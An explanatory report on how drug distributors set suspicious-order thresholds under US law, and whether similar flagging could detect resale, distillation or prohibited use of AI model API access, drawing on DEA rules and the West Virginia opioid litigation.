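# Suspicious-order thresholds for controlled drugs, and whether they can flag diverted access to AI models

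## What is diversion, and what would it mean for access to an AI model?

Diversion means passing a lawfully supplied good to unauthorised users or uses. In the United States, the term is used mainly in drug law. For example, a factory makes oxycodone legally and a wholesaler legally ships it to a pharmacy, but some of the tablets then reach people who have no prescription. US law requires wholesalers to watch for this by looking for orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern. Companies that sell access to AI models have a similar concern. A paying customer may pass the access to people the company refuses to serve, use the model's answers to build a rival model, or use the model for a forbidden purpose. Whether the wholesalers' method could find such customers is an open question, and the answer depends on how similar the two trades are.

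### The closed system for controlled drugs

The Controlled Substances Act, the main federal statute on drugs that people may abuse, sorts these drugs into schedules. Oxycodone and hydrocodone are in Schedule II, which is for drugs with an accepted medical use and a high potential for abuse. Anyone who handles controlled drugs as a business or profession must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). This includes manufacturers, distributors (the wholesalers that ship to pharmacies), pharmacies, hospitals and prescribing doctors. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authorities Under the Controlled Substances Act to Combat the Opioid Crisis* (2018) describes this as a "closed system", in which registrants may lawfully distribute drugs among themselves.

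Manufacturers and distributors may sell opioids only to other registrants. A distributor ships to a pharmacy when the pharmacy places an order, and the pharmacist dispenses the drugs to patients, who must present a valid prescription instead of registering.

Judge Keenan (2025) defined diversion as the transfer of legally prescribed controlled substances for illicit purposes in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation*, a suit by two West Virginia local governments against the three largest opioid distributors. Diversion can happen at any point in this chain. A thief can empty a truck, a pharmacist can sell without a prescription, a doctor can write prescriptions for cash, or a patient can sell leftover pills. In some of these cases the paperwork is in order, so a registered pharmacy and a signed prescription don't prove that the drugs went where they should.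 For example, internet pharmacies, a particular concern of the DEA, filled prescriptions that a doctor had approved based on an online questionnaire, without any real relationship to the patient.

Distributors have to look for diversion mostly because the DEA cannot inspect everyone. The agency has more than two million registrants, according to its *Diversion News January 2026*. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) reports that the DEA had fewer than 700 diversion investigators in April 2025, against more than 1.9 million medical practitioners. That is over 2,700 practitioners per investigator. The DEA's annual plan of scheduled investigations set no number for practitioners, and an official told the auditors that the agency lacked the staff to schedule them. Investigations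 of doctors generally start with a complaint or a tip.

A valid DEA registration is also weak evidence about what its holder is doing now. Between fiscal years 2022 and 2024, the DEA's computer system approved about 1.5 million renewals without further review by a specialist or investigator, and the agency could not find a documented risk assessment behind that practice. The auditors sampled 300 registered practitioners from ten states. Nearly all had active state licences, but three had expired ones. Eight had arrests and periods of professional probation on their state records, and DEA staff had sent only two of them on for the further review that the agency's own procedure requires. These numbers are small and come from a sample that the auditors chose by judgment, so they are a poor guide to the rate among all registrants.

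So the law relies on registrants, who, as Keenan put it, must police themselves as well. Distributors are well placed to do this because there are few of them and each sees many orders. The three defendants in the West Virginia case hold about 90% of the opioid distribution market. A pharmacy's orders also reflect the prescriptions of all the doctors whose patients use it, so a distributor that monitors the pharmacy is indirectly monitoring prescribers whom no investigator is scheduled to visit.

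The duty mainly requires a registrant to design and operate a system to identify suspicious orders, and to tell the DEA when it discovers one. Suspicious orders include those of unusual size, those of unusual frequency and those that deviate substantially from a normal pattern, and the list is not exhaustive. Since 2007 the DEA has also made clear that a distributor may not simply ship such an order and report it. The DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A* (2023) states that neither the statute nor the regulations set quantitative limits or require registrants to set them. Many companies do set thresholds, each using its own formula, and somebody holds and reviews any order above them.

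### How an AI company sells access

Businesses mostly reach an AI model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model and receive answers. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, for example, a customer who wants to use the company's Claude models opens an account and normally generates an API key, a secret string that the customer's software attaches to each request. Every answer comes with an identifier for the organisation that the key belongs to, so Anthropic can tie each request to an account.

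The meter counts tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Rate limits* caps requests and tokens per minute, and spending per month. The monthly cap is $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on which of the three standard tiers a customer is in, and customers who negotiate their own arrangement have no monthly cap. New customers may start with lower limits, partly to guard against fraud and abuse, and these rise automatically as they build a history of use. An account that reaches its cap stops working until the next month unless the customer obtains a higher one. A drug distributor's threshold also limits what a pharmacy can order in a month, but an employee is supposed to review the order that crossed it and decide whether it is suspicious.

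A customer also accepts the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* permit customers to build the model into products for their own end users. They forbid reselling the service without Anthropic's express approval and using it to train competing models. They also require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and what they are using the service for, which gives Anthropic a contractual basis for know-your-customer (KYC) checks. OpenAI's *Business Terms* are similar. Customers may offer applications to end users, but may not buy, sell or transfer API keys, lease out their accounts, or use the outputs to develop competing models.

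Anthropic also does not sell to customers in certain countries, including China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it extended this restriction to organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places, wherever the organisations themselves operate. Anthropic said it did this because companies from restricted regions had kept gaining access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

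Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic runs some of these cloud services itself, and the cloud company runs others. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon's cloud arm AWS processes the data, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. Permitted resellers also sell access. Opti9, a cloud services firm, reports that it needed separate approval from Anthropic before it could resell Claude through Bedrock. Westcon-Comstor's *Bringing Anthropic’s Claude to the channel through AWS* announces an agreement that lets the technology wholesaler's own partners offer the models. Access to Claude can therefore lawfully pass through as many companies on its way to the user as a drug does between factory and patient.

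Access to an AI model is not closed in the same sense as drug distribution. A drug distributor can look up whether a pharmacy has a DEA registration, while an AI company has its own customer records and whatever it asks its resellers to collect. The people using a customer's product may have no relationship with the AI company. Private contracts also largely determine what is permitted, with sanctions and export law behind them.

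### Three kinds of AI diversion

Three different things could go by the name of diversion here, and a signal that exposes one may be useless for another.

Access to an AI model can be diverted when an account holder the company has accepted lets someone use the model whom the company would have refused. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in China who advertise openly, take payment in yuan, and forward each customer's request to Claude or ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports, citing one occupant, that six of the roughly 30 tenants in a single Beijing office building are in this trade.

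Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. Distillation becomes diversion when a customer does it to a supplier's model in breach of the supplier's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. The customer copies the model's ability to produce answers and keeps that ability after the account is closed.

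A customer's own prohibited use counts as diversion because the definition covers uses as well as users. The access stays with the account holder and nobody copies the model, but the customer asks for help with something the usage policy prohibits, such as a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon.

These kinds of diversion overlap in practice. The laboratories that Anthropic accused bought much of their access from commercial proxy services, so the same traffic involved both resale and distillation. The distinction is still useful because a supplier would have to notice something different in each case: that the wrong person is using the model, that the answers are going into a training set, or that a particular request is dangerous.

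Passing access to barred users is the form of diversion that most resembles a pharmacy diverting pills. In both cases, an approved buyer draws on a lawful supply and passes it to people the supplier never agreed to serve. The buyer has to keep ordering for as long as the outside demand lasts, and its orders should in principle exceed what its legitimate business needs. A drug threshold is meant to detect that excess. The parallel is weakened, however, by the fact that honest API customers also serve other people. A company with a popular writing assistant and a reseller with a few thousand barred subscribers may both send large volumes of varied requests from one account, so volume alone does not distinguish them.

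The nearest drug parallel to distillation would be a chemist who buys tablets to work out the formula, although the chemist needs only a handful and the distiller may want millions of answers. A prohibited use is closer to a patient with a valid prescription who crushes and injects the tablets, and it can involve an ordinary quantity.

### Where pills and API calls differ

A pill can be taken only once, so the harm that diverted pills can do is roughly proportional to their number. A model's answers can be stored, copied and resold, and a large enough collection of them can train a system that no longer needs the original. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of the harm from distillation, and they hardly measure the harm from a prohibited use at all, because a single answer might be enough to cause it. Resale is again closer to drug diversion, because a barred user with a new question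 needs a new call to the model, which the supplier can count. The supplier can also cut off access by suspending the account, whereas a drug distributor cannot recall tablets that a pharmacy has already sold. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to suspend an account as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the rules.

For each lawfully dispensed pill, a licensed prescriber has also vouched for that drug going to that patient, and can lose their licence for doing so falsely. The internet pharmacies show how badly this safeguard can fail, but it gives an investigator something to check an order against. No one vouches for individual prompts to an AI model, and at most the customer has told the provider once, in general terms, what the account is for.

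The third difference favours the AI company. An order for oxycodone lists the drug, strength, quantity and date, but nothing about the patients, though distributors do learn more by visiting pharmacies and asking questions. An AI company can often read the request itself. OpenAI's terms, for example, allow it to use customers' content to enforce its policies. That content is potentially far more informative than a purchase record, but when a partner runs the cloud platform, the model's maker may not handle the requests. Reading a request also does not always reveal its purpose. Anthropic published an example of the kind of prompt it had seen in distillation traffic, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and reason transparently. An ordinary office worker could have written it, and it became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds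 of coordinated accounts.

### Base rate, false-positive rate and precision

Any rule for picking out diverting customers will miss some of them and flag some legitimate ones. Three quantities describe how useful the flags are. The base rate is the share of all customers who are diverting. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate customers that the rule flags. Precision is the share of flagged customers who are diverting, and it matters most to the person who investigates the flags.

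Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 are diverting access, a base rate of 1%. Its rule catches 80 of the 100 and has a false-positive rate of 2%, so it also flags 198 of the 9,900 legitimate customers. Precision is therefore 80 out of 278 flags, or about 29%. Roughly seven flags in ten are for legitimate customers, even though the rule flags only 2% of them.

In general, with base rate *b*, false-positive rate *f*, and *d* for the share of diverting customers that the rule catches,

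precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When diversion is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If only 10 of the 10,000 customers are diverting, the same rule catches 8 of them and wrongly flags about 200 others, so precision falls to around 4%.

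## How do distributors and pharmacies decide that an order is suspicious?

US drug law describes the kinds of order that distributors should treat as suspicious but gives no numbers, so each company chooses what to compare an order with. That choice affects how many legitimate customers a rule flags and how many diverting ones it catches. Distributors' formulas can give opposite results for the same pharmacy.

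### The legal definition

The older of the two legal texts, DEA regulation 21 CFR 1301.74(b), imposes a duty to detect suspicious orders and report them to the local DEA office. Its examples are orders of unusual size, orders of unusual frequency, and orders that deviate substantially from the normal pattern.

In 2018 Congress wrote almost the same words into the Controlled Substances Act. The DEA (2025) reproduces both texts in its training for registrants. Under 21 U.S.C. 802(57), a suspicious order "may include, but is not limited to" the same three kinds of order. Another provision, 21 U.S.C. 832, repeats the duties to detect and report these orders, and adds that a registrant's system for detecting them must comply with federal and state privacy law. The Attorney General had a year to set up a central database for the reports and must share information from it with the states.

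The DEA opened that database in October 2019. According to DEA's *Suspicious Orders Report System (SORS)*, filing a report there satisfies the duty to notify, and only registrants that distribute controlled drugs to other registrants should use it. The system therefore covers a pharmacy's order to a wholesaler but not a patient's prescription, which the pharmacist must judge under separate rules.

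Neither text defines "unusual", "normal" or "substantially". An order may be unusual for the pharmacy that placed it but ordinary for pharmacies of its size, or the other way round. The texts also don't specify a period for measuring frequency, or whether a distributor should look at each drug separately or at all opioids together.

The rules also don't specify how much doubt makes an order suspicious. This question arose in the case of Masters Pharmaceutical, a wholesaler that lost its DEA registration. An administrative law judge thought Masters needed to report an order only if diversion was likely. The head of the DEA disagreed, because a suspicion can rest on slight or inconclusive evidence. In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), Judge Pillard upheld the agency's decision, reasoning that an order out of line with a six-month trend is unusual in the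 ordinary sense of the word. If a distributor builds its formula around the regulation's wording, every order over its limit may therefore be legally suspicious until somebody clears it.

In January 2023 guidance, the DEA stated that it has no role in setting or revising the thresholds that companies choose, and that a company may decide to have none. The DEA expressly applied this to medication for opioid use disorder, which includes buprenorphine. Any cap on a pharmacy's orders is therefore set by its supplier.

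### The 2020 proposal

A more detailed rule has been in draft since November 2020, when the DEA published *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020) in the Federal Register. HDA (2021), the distributors' trade association, called it the first substantive change to the suspicious-order regulation in almost 50 years. The draft introduces a category, "orders received under suspicious circumstances", for orders that look wrong but that nobody has yet investigated. A distributor that receives one can either report it at once and refuse to ship it, or investigate first. If the distributor dispels every suspicious circumstance within seven calendar days, the order is not suspicious, and the distributor may ship it without a report as long as it keeps a record of the investigation. Otherwise, it must report the order and refuse to ship it.

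A report under the DEA's proposed rule would identify the buyer, the product, the strength and the quantity. It would also have to state what made the order suspicious, according to FDA Law Blog's *Further Musings about DEA’s “Suspicious Order” Proposed Rule* (2020). The DEA complained that many earlier reports had given no reason. Some companies had just sent in a list of their largest buyers.

The DEA also criticized thresholds in the Federal Register notice. It said that some companies had designed systems that "relied solely on rigid formulas that may not identify suspicious orders", while others had treated size, pattern and frequency as the only grounds for suspicion. The DEA was arguing for its own rule, but its complaint has a basis in the 2018 statute, which explicitly leaves the list of grounds open.

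The draft has not become law, as far as the public record shows. The DEA was still teaching the old regulation in its November 2025 training. On 8 September 2026, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules before agencies issue them, had only one DEA rule under review, and it concerned telemedicine (OIRA, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review*, 2026). The DEA's list of notices from July to early December 2026 includes no final rule on suspicious orders either (DEA, 2026).

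That list does include a "60-day notice" of 29 July 2026 with the same title as the 2020 proposal. Agencies use such notices to seek public comment on what information a paperwork requirement collects, from whom, and how much time it takes. The DEA published several others that summer, on order forms and record-keeping, so the July notice most likely concerns the burden of reporting suspicious orders. A notice of this type cannot change which orders count as suspicious.

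### Formulas that compare a pharmacy with its peers

A threshold is usually a baseline for normal buying, multiplied by a number that leaves some room above it. The baseline can come from similar customers' purchases or from the same customer's past purchases.

The DEA itself once published a formula with a peer baseline. It comes from the agency's Chemical Handler's Manual, a guide for businesses that sell chemicals from which people can make illegal drugs, such as the pseudoephedrine in cold medicines. DEA's *Knowing Your Customer/Suspicious Orders Reporting* sets out the steps. The distributor takes all customers of one type (hospitals, pharmacies or others) that one distribution centre serves, and adds up what they bought of the item over the past twelve months. It then counts the customer-months in which a purchase took place. If a pharmacy bought the item in only six months of the year,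 it contributes six. Dividing the total by this count gives the average purchase in an active month, and multiplying the average by a factor gives the limit:

limit = factor × (total quantity bought ÷ active customer-months)

The factor is 3 for the more tightly controlled products and 8 for the rest, including over-the-counter medicines.

Suppose a distribution centre serves ten pharmacies. Eight buy 5,000 doses every month, and the other two buy 5,000 a month for only six months of the year. That makes 540,000 doses over 108 active customer-months, so the average is 5,000 and the limit, at three times the average, is 15,000. If the empty months counted, the average would be 4,500 and the limit 13,500. Leaving out the empty months makes the rule slightly more lenient, but it keeps occasional buyers from lowering the average and making regular buyers' orders look excessive.

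The average includes customers who are diverting drugs, so their purchases raise the limit. If 95 of 100 pharmacies buy 5,000 doses a month and five buy 50,000, the average is 7,250 and the limit, at three times the average, is 21,750. The five still exceed the limit, but they have raised it by almost half, so a pharmacy buying 20,000 doses, four times the usual amount, now passes. The formula stops working in a very small group. If a centre served only three pharmacies, one that bought heavily every month could never exceed the limit, because three times the average would equal the combined purchases of all three.

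The manual's system reports a customer that exceeds the limit in two consecutive months, or in three months out of any six, so a one-off surge, such as a pharmacy restocking after a flood, does not lead to a report. However, a pharmacy could also buy any quantity in January, March, July and September every year without being reported. The reports go out at the end of the month, by which time the distributor has normally shipped the goods. In its 2020 proposal, the DEA criticised end-of-month reports of "excessive purchases" for that reason.

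It is doubtful whether the formula was ever suitable for opioids. Its use was voluntary, and its wording applies the factor of 3 to controlled drugs that contain a listed chemical, and oxycodone does not contain one. But the instructions also mention a separate monthly report for controlled substances in Schedules II to V, so a distributor could have read them as covering opioids.

Cardinal Health, one of the three defendants in the West Virginia suit, also began with a peer baseline. It grouped pharmacies by size, took the average for each group and multiplied it by 4. Grouping makes the comparison fairer, since a busy city pharmacy buys more than a village one. But it can also hide diversion if a pharmacy's size reflects its sales of the drugs in question, because a diverting pharmacy will then move into a group with a higher average and get a higher limit.

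From 2012, Cardinal based a pharmacy's limit on its total prescriptions and a normal mix of products. Suppose that a drug normally accounts for 2% of the doses a pharmacy dispenses. A pharmacy that dispenses 300,000 doses of all medicines a month would then have a limit of 6,000 doses of that drug, and one that dispenses 500,000 would have a limit of 10,000. The limit grows only if the rest of the business grows too. This is probably the best of the peer comparisons, because diversion tends to increase sales of a few drugs without increasing sales of others, such as blood-pressure tablets. However, the distributor needs to know the pharmacy's total dispensing, which its own sales records may not show.

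### Formulas that compare a pharmacy with its own past

Masters based each pharmacy's limits on its own order history, with no multiplier. As Pillard describes it, a computer program totaled the doses of each controlled drug that a pharmacy had ordered in each of the previous six calendar months, and the highest monthly total became the pharmacy's limit for that drug. If the orders in any 30-day period exceeded the limit, the program held the latest order for review.

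The program held orders on two other grounds, which correspond to frequency and pattern in the regulation. It held an order if the pharmacy had submitted more order forms in 30 days than in any of the previous six months, or if the order's timing was unusual for that pharmacy. For example, a pharmacy with a limit of 4,300 doses might normally send one order a week. If it started sending nine orders a month for 450 doses each, its total of 4,050 would stay under the limit, but the number of orders would trigger a hold.

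A limit without a multiplier is easily exceeded. If a pharmacy's demand varies at random around a constant level, each of any seven consecutive months is equally likely to be the highest, so the latest month will exceed each of the previous six about one time in seven. An honest pharmacy would therefore trigger a hold on each drug nearly twice a year, and more often under the actual program, which counted any 30-day period instead of calendar months.

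AmerisourceBergen, another of the West Virginia defendants, set a much looser limit of three times the customer's average monthly orders over four months. Random variation or steady growth will rarely push a pharmacy over such a limit. A pharmacy that started at 4,000 doses a month and increased its orders by 50% every month would be buying more than 45,000 a month after six months without ever crossing the limit, because its average would rise too.

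McKesson, the third defendant, at first used a fixed trigger of 8,000 doses for every pharmacy. A fixed number is simple, and a customer cannot raise it by buying more. But a small pharmacy could go from 1,000 doses a month to 7,900 without being flagged, while a large one with a steady and legitimate demand for 8,500 would be flagged every month. The company later switched to limits specific to each customer. These can account for differences between pharmacies, but their effectiveness depends on how the company sets each limit and how readily it agrees to raise it.

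### One pharmacy under five rules

A pharmacy might order 4,000, 4,200, 3,900, 4,100, 4,300 and 4,000 doses of a drug in six successive months, then 9,000 in the seventh. Similar pharmacies average 5,000 a month. The seventh order is more than twice the pharmacy's largest previous order.

| Rule | How it sets the limit | Limit in doses | Does it flag 9,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | Highest of the last six months | 4,300 | Yes |
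| McKesson's early rule | Fixed number | 8,000 | Yes |
| AmerisourceBergen | Own four-month average of 4,075, times 3 | 12,225 | No |
| DEA manual | Peer average of 5,000, times 3 | 15,000 | No |
| Cardinal's early rule | Size-group average of 5,000, times 4 | 20,000 | No |

The highest limit is almost five times the lowest. With the manual's other factor, 8, the limit would be 40,000. The multiplier matters more here than the choice between the pharmacy's own history and its peers, because the two averages are fairly close, at 4,075 and 5,000. An order of 9,000 is about twice either average, so a limit set at three or more times either one would not flag it.

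None of this shows which rules classify this pharmacy correctly. A nearby competitor may have closed or a hospice may have opened, but a clinic that writes prescriptions for cash may also have moved in. A distributor looking only at the seven numbers cannot tell these cases apart.

The rules also differ in how they respond if the pharmacy orders 9,000 doses again in the eighth month. Under the Masters rule, the pharmacy's highest month is now 9,000, so the second order passes. AmerisourceBergen's limit has also risen, from 12,225 to 16,050, and after four months at 9,000 it would be 27,000. A limit based on a pharmacy's own past orders therefore gives a distributor one chance, or at most a few, to notice a lasting change before the new level becomes normal. McKesson's fixed trigger would keep flagging the pharmacy every month. The peer rules would never flag it in this example, and their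 limits would move only if other pharmacies' orders changed too.

If a pharmacy diverts drugs from its first day, its orders never look unusual against its own history, so only a comparison with other pharmacies or a fixed limit can expose it. A company can combine these rules and review any order that exceeds at least one limit. This will catch more diversion than any single rule, but it will also flag every legitimate pharmacy that any of the rules would flag.

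All five rules, as described here, count doses. If a pharmacy kept ordering 4,000 oxycodone tablets a month but switched from the 5 mg strength to the 30 mg strength, it would receive six times as much of the drug with no change in its dose count. To notice the switch, the distributor would also have to check the strength of the tablets.

### Brands, makers and strengths

A request for a particular brand, maker or strength is one of the more telling red flags unrelated to order size. Two manufacturers' 30 mg oxycodone tablets contain the same drug in the same amount, so a patient usually has little medical reason to insist on one of them. A dealer may have a commercial reason. Buyers identify loose, unlabelled tablets by colour, shape and imprint, and the versions they recognise are easier to sell and can fetch a higher price. Someone who refuses an equivalent from another maker may therefore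 be planning to resell the tablets. The same goes for someone who asks for a tablet by its street name, since that is the name under which it sells.

Some patients ask for a particular brand for innocent reasons, such as a reaction to an inactive ingredient or distrust of a tablet that looks different from last month's. A brand request is therefore better evidence of diversion when it comes with another sign, such as an offer to pay cash or a refusal of any other strength.

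The DEA includes similar preferences in its 2025 list of red flags for distributors and manufacturers. One is a practitioner (a doctor or other prescriber who buys stock directly) purchasing a single strength of a drug over a long period. Another is a large purchase of plain buprenorphine with little or none of the version that also contains naloxone. Both versions treat opioid addiction, but the naloxone is there to discourage injection, so plain buprenorphine is more attractive to people who want to misuse it. Doctors do prescribe the plain version for good reasons, for example to patients who cannot tolerate naloxone.

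The guidelines for chemical sellers apply the same reasoning to packaging, advising distributors to be wary of customers who buy only the largest size available or ask for bottles of 60 tablets or more. Larger packs suit someone who intends to process the contents, and an ordinary shop has no obvious reason to stock only large packs.

A distributor can look for some of these preferences by computer. Every order carries a National Drug Code, and the same DEA training says the code's three parts identify the firm that owns the product, the strength and the package size. A distributor could work out what share of a pharmacy's oxycodone comes from one maker in one strength, and compare it with the share at similar pharmacies. The DEA's list mentions high-volume purchases by drug code, but only for practitioners.

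Many pharmacies buy whichever generic version their distributor has in stock, so a high share of purchases from one maker may reflect the distributor's stock rather than the pharmacy's preference. The share is more informative if the pharmacy had a choice, and most informative if it turned down a cheaper equivalent. A sales representative who takes the pharmacy's call knows whether it did, but a purchase record shows only what the pharmacy bought.

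### Other signs that a distributor can see

A high share of controlled drugs is another warning sign, and the DEA's list for distributors includes customers that sell more controlled than non-controlled products. An ordinary pharmacy sells large amounts of antibiotics, blood-pressure tablets and diabetes medicines. If it sells 300,000 doses a month in total, 9,000 doses of an opioid make up 3% of its business, but if it sells only 15,000, they make up 60%, which is hard to explain for a neighbourhood pharmacy. Cardinal's later formula in effect turned this warning sign into a limit.

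Customers can disguise the share by ordering a few other products for show. The chemical guidelines include a warning about customers who appear to sell other pharmaceutical products only "in token amounts". The share can also be wrong without any deceit, because a pharmacy may buy its controlled drugs from one wholesaler and everything else from another. Masters therefore required its staff, before clearing a held order, to obtain a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the past month.

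Buying the same drug from several suppliers is also a red flag. A pharmacy that wants 12,000 doses can order 4,000 from each of three distributors and look average to all of them. Wholesalers can get some help from the DEA's records, which show how many suppliers a pharmacy has used in the past six months and how much it has bought in total. The DEA notes that the industry had asked for this lookup tool to help with due diligence.

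Once customers know a threshold, how they order around it can also be evidence. The chemical guidelines list customers who push to buy more than the seller's limit, and customers who repeatedly buy exactly the limit at the shortest interval the seller allows. At the retail level, they mention groups in which each member buys the maximum. These orders are all within the limit, but look odd because they are so close to it. An honest pharmacy's orders should vary with its patients' needs and only occasionally fall just below the distributor's limit.

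How a customer pays can also make an order suspicious. The law on listed chemicals, 21 U.S.C. 830, requires sellers to report an uncommon method of payment or delivery. The definition for controlled drugs doesn't name either, but its wording is open-ended enough to include them. The chemical guidelines list several warning signs, including payment by cash, cashier's cheque or postal money order, reluctance to open a credit account, and refusal to tell a distributor who the buyer's own customers are or where the buyer intends to resell.

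Some of the signs on that list are weak, and a few could be unfair. For example, difficulty pronouncing chemical names and unbusinesslike communications would count against an honest shopkeeper whose first language is not English. The guidelines warn that no single indicator makes an order suspicious and that a purchase showing one or more of them may have a legitimate explanation. But they give no method for weighing several signs together, so two careful employees could reach different conclusions about the same customer.

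### What the pharmacist sees

A distributor's records don't show how a pharmacy dispenses the drugs it orders. The 9,000 doses in the example might go to 300 patients with 30 tablets each, or to 75 patients with 120 tablets each, and the order would look the same. The pharmacist has the prescriptions and can see the patient's name and address, the prescriber, the dose and usually the method of payment. The DEA therefore gives pharmacies a separate list of red flags, most of which concern people and prescriptions.

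Distance is one of them. Patients normally use a doctor and a pharmacy near home or work, so a long journey to either suggests that nearer ones have refused them, or that this pharmacy is known for not asking questions. The DEA doesn't specify a number of miles, and a rural patient or someone seeing a specialist may have to travel far. Distance is a stronger sign if several patients from the same distant clinic arrive together with similar prescriptions. The list also includes that pattern as a separate item, as well as similar prescriptions for several members of one household.

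Cash payment is also a red flag at the pharmacy counter, but the DEA limits it to patients who have Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) or private insurance. Uninsured patients have an ordinary reason to pay cash, but an insured patient who chooses to pay the full price avoids a claim that might alert the insurer to a second supply of the same drug.

Pharmacists also recognize certain combinations of drugs as suspicious, most notoriously an opioid with a benzodiazepine (a class of sedatives that includes alprazolam) and the muscle relaxant carisoprodol. Each has medical uses, but the other two strengthen the opioid's effect, and the combination can stop a person from breathing. The DEA's list includes inappropriate combinations of controlled substances in general, drugs that make no sense for the patient's condition, and prescribers who do not adjust the dose to the individual.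 If every patient of a clinic receives the same drug in the same strength and quantity, the prescriptions probably do not reflect an examination of each patient.

A distributor can see some of this indirectly. A pharmacy that fills many prescriptions for a dangerous combination will order more of each drug in it, and a distributor that compares its orders across drugs may notice them rising together. Visits can also help. Pillard mentions that Masters' staff could look for a long line of people waiting for prescriptions at an odd time of day, or several cars with out-of-state plates in a customer's parking lot. These are outward signs of the groups and distant patients on the pharmacist's list.

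The pharmacist has much better evidence than the distributor, but a pharmacist who is careless or profits from the trade can see every red flag on the list and still fill the prescriptions. The distributor also earns money from each sale, but it can compare the pharmacy with hundreds of others.

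## How well has flagging worked for controlled drugs?

Judging how well a threshold works requires knowing which flagged pharmacies were really diverting drugs, and lawsuits and audits have rarely established that. They do show what distributors did with their own flags, how much the number of flags depends on the rule, and what the DEA did with the reports. Pharmacies have also described how the limits have harmed their patients.

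### One pharmacy, 775 orders over the limit

Much of the evidence comes from the West Virginia suit against AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson. In *Cabell County Commission v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation et al*, the trial judge, Faber (2022), found that the three distributors shipped 51.3 million doses of oxycodone and hydrocodone to retail pharmacies in the city of Huntington and Cabell County between 2006 and 2014. The area had nearly 150,000 residents, so this was about 340 doses per person.

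Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 orders from one Cabell County pharmacy as over the limit, three or four a week, and reported 16 of them to the DEA, according to Keenan, who wrote the appeals court's opinion. The company therefore reported about 2% of the orders it flagged.

On its own, that figure fits two explanations. If AmerisourceBergen investigated the other 759 orders properly and cleared them, its threshold was raising almost 50 false alarms for every order worth reporting. If its staff cleared them without a proper investigation, the threshold worked and the review failed.

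Keenan does not name the pharmacy, but it was probably Safescript, in Huntington, which was the focus of much of the plaintiffs' case against AmerisourceBergen. AmerisourceBergen investigated Safescript in 2007 after noticing its hydrocodone purchases. The local account manager sent in a questionnaire and photographs, and compliance staff did some research online and concluded that nothing indicated diversion. The account manager, who visited about every other week for several years, testified that he never saw a red flag. But he worked in sales, so AmerisourceBergen was relying partly on someone with an interest in keeping the customer. In 2012 the DEA raided Safescript and shut it down, but Faber noted that the plaintiffs had no evidence that any Safescript pills were diverted or that anyone had prosecuted its owner or pharmacists.

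The distributors also avoided flags by raising the limits. According to Keenan, they often did this when a pharmacy was close to its limit. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned certain customers that they were nearing their limits, so they could ask for an increase and avoid "a bunch of orders" going to the DEA. The company adjusted another pharmacy's limit because opioids were its "primary business", and less than a year later the DEA blocked that pharmacy from buying opioids. McKesson appears to have raised one pharmacy's limit by about 30% because it was marketing its opioid business aggressively to doctors, including one who later lost his licence for excessive prescribing.

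Some McKesson employees described the company's threshold increases as "almost automatic". Others testified that they followed set procedures, and Cardinal's employees said they evaluated each request extensively. A pharmacy with growing legitimate demand does sometimes need a higher limit. But if the distributor raises the limit before the pharmacy crosses it, nobody has to explain an order over the old limit, and the threshold no longer works as a test.

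The number of reports a company filed is a poor guide to how vigilant it was, because companies changed what they reported. Until early 2009, McKesson's distribution centres faxed the DEA daily lists of purchases that exceeded three times the monthly average. Under a new programme that began in May 2008, the company automatically blocked every order over a pharmacy's limit, but told the DEA about an order only if it still seemed suspicious after three levels of review. A McKesson employee testified that he had explained this to the DEA in November 2008 and that officials did not object. McKesson reported almost nothing in 2008 and 2009. From 2013 it reported every order it blocked, and the number of reports rose.

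Faber ruled for the distributors in July 2022. In his view, the law required them only to guard against supplying pharmacies that were in effect part of the illicit market, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the distributors supplied any. The appeals court vacated that judgment on 28 October 2025. Keenan held that distributors must examine each order for signs of diversion, because much of the damage is done by the time a pharmacy is plainly serving the illicit market. She sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the distributors acted unreasonably and whether their conduct caused the harm, this time taking into account the raised limits and the small number of reports.

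### Six rules applied to the same shipments

The plaintiffs' main witness on thresholds was James Rafalski, a former DEA investigator who had worked on the Masters case. He presented six rules that the distributors could have used, which he called Methods A to F. Craig McCann, a data analyst, then calculated how many doses each rule would have flagged among the distributors' shipments to Huntington and Cabell County. The records began in 1996 for Cardinal, 2002 for AmerisourceBergen and 2004 for McKesson, and all ended in 2018.

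Faber's findings give the results separately for oxycodone and hydrocodone. For oxycodone, the shares of doses flagged were as follows:

| Method | What it flags | AmerisourceBergen | Cardinal | McKesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The first order above the highest of the past six months, and every order after it | 90.6% | 93.1% | 87.9% |
| B | Only the orders above a cap taken from a six-month period | 29.4% | 65.9% | 20.2% |
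| C | Orders above twice the average for the state or nation over the past 12 months | 81.8% | 81.5% | 60.4% |
| D | The same, at three times the average | 65.3% | 55.7% | 25.2% |
| E | Orders above 8,000 doses per customer per month | 81.5% | 77.2% | 52.7% |
| F | Orders above a daily maximum on a list in the warehouse vault | 97.3% | 96.2% | 93.2% |

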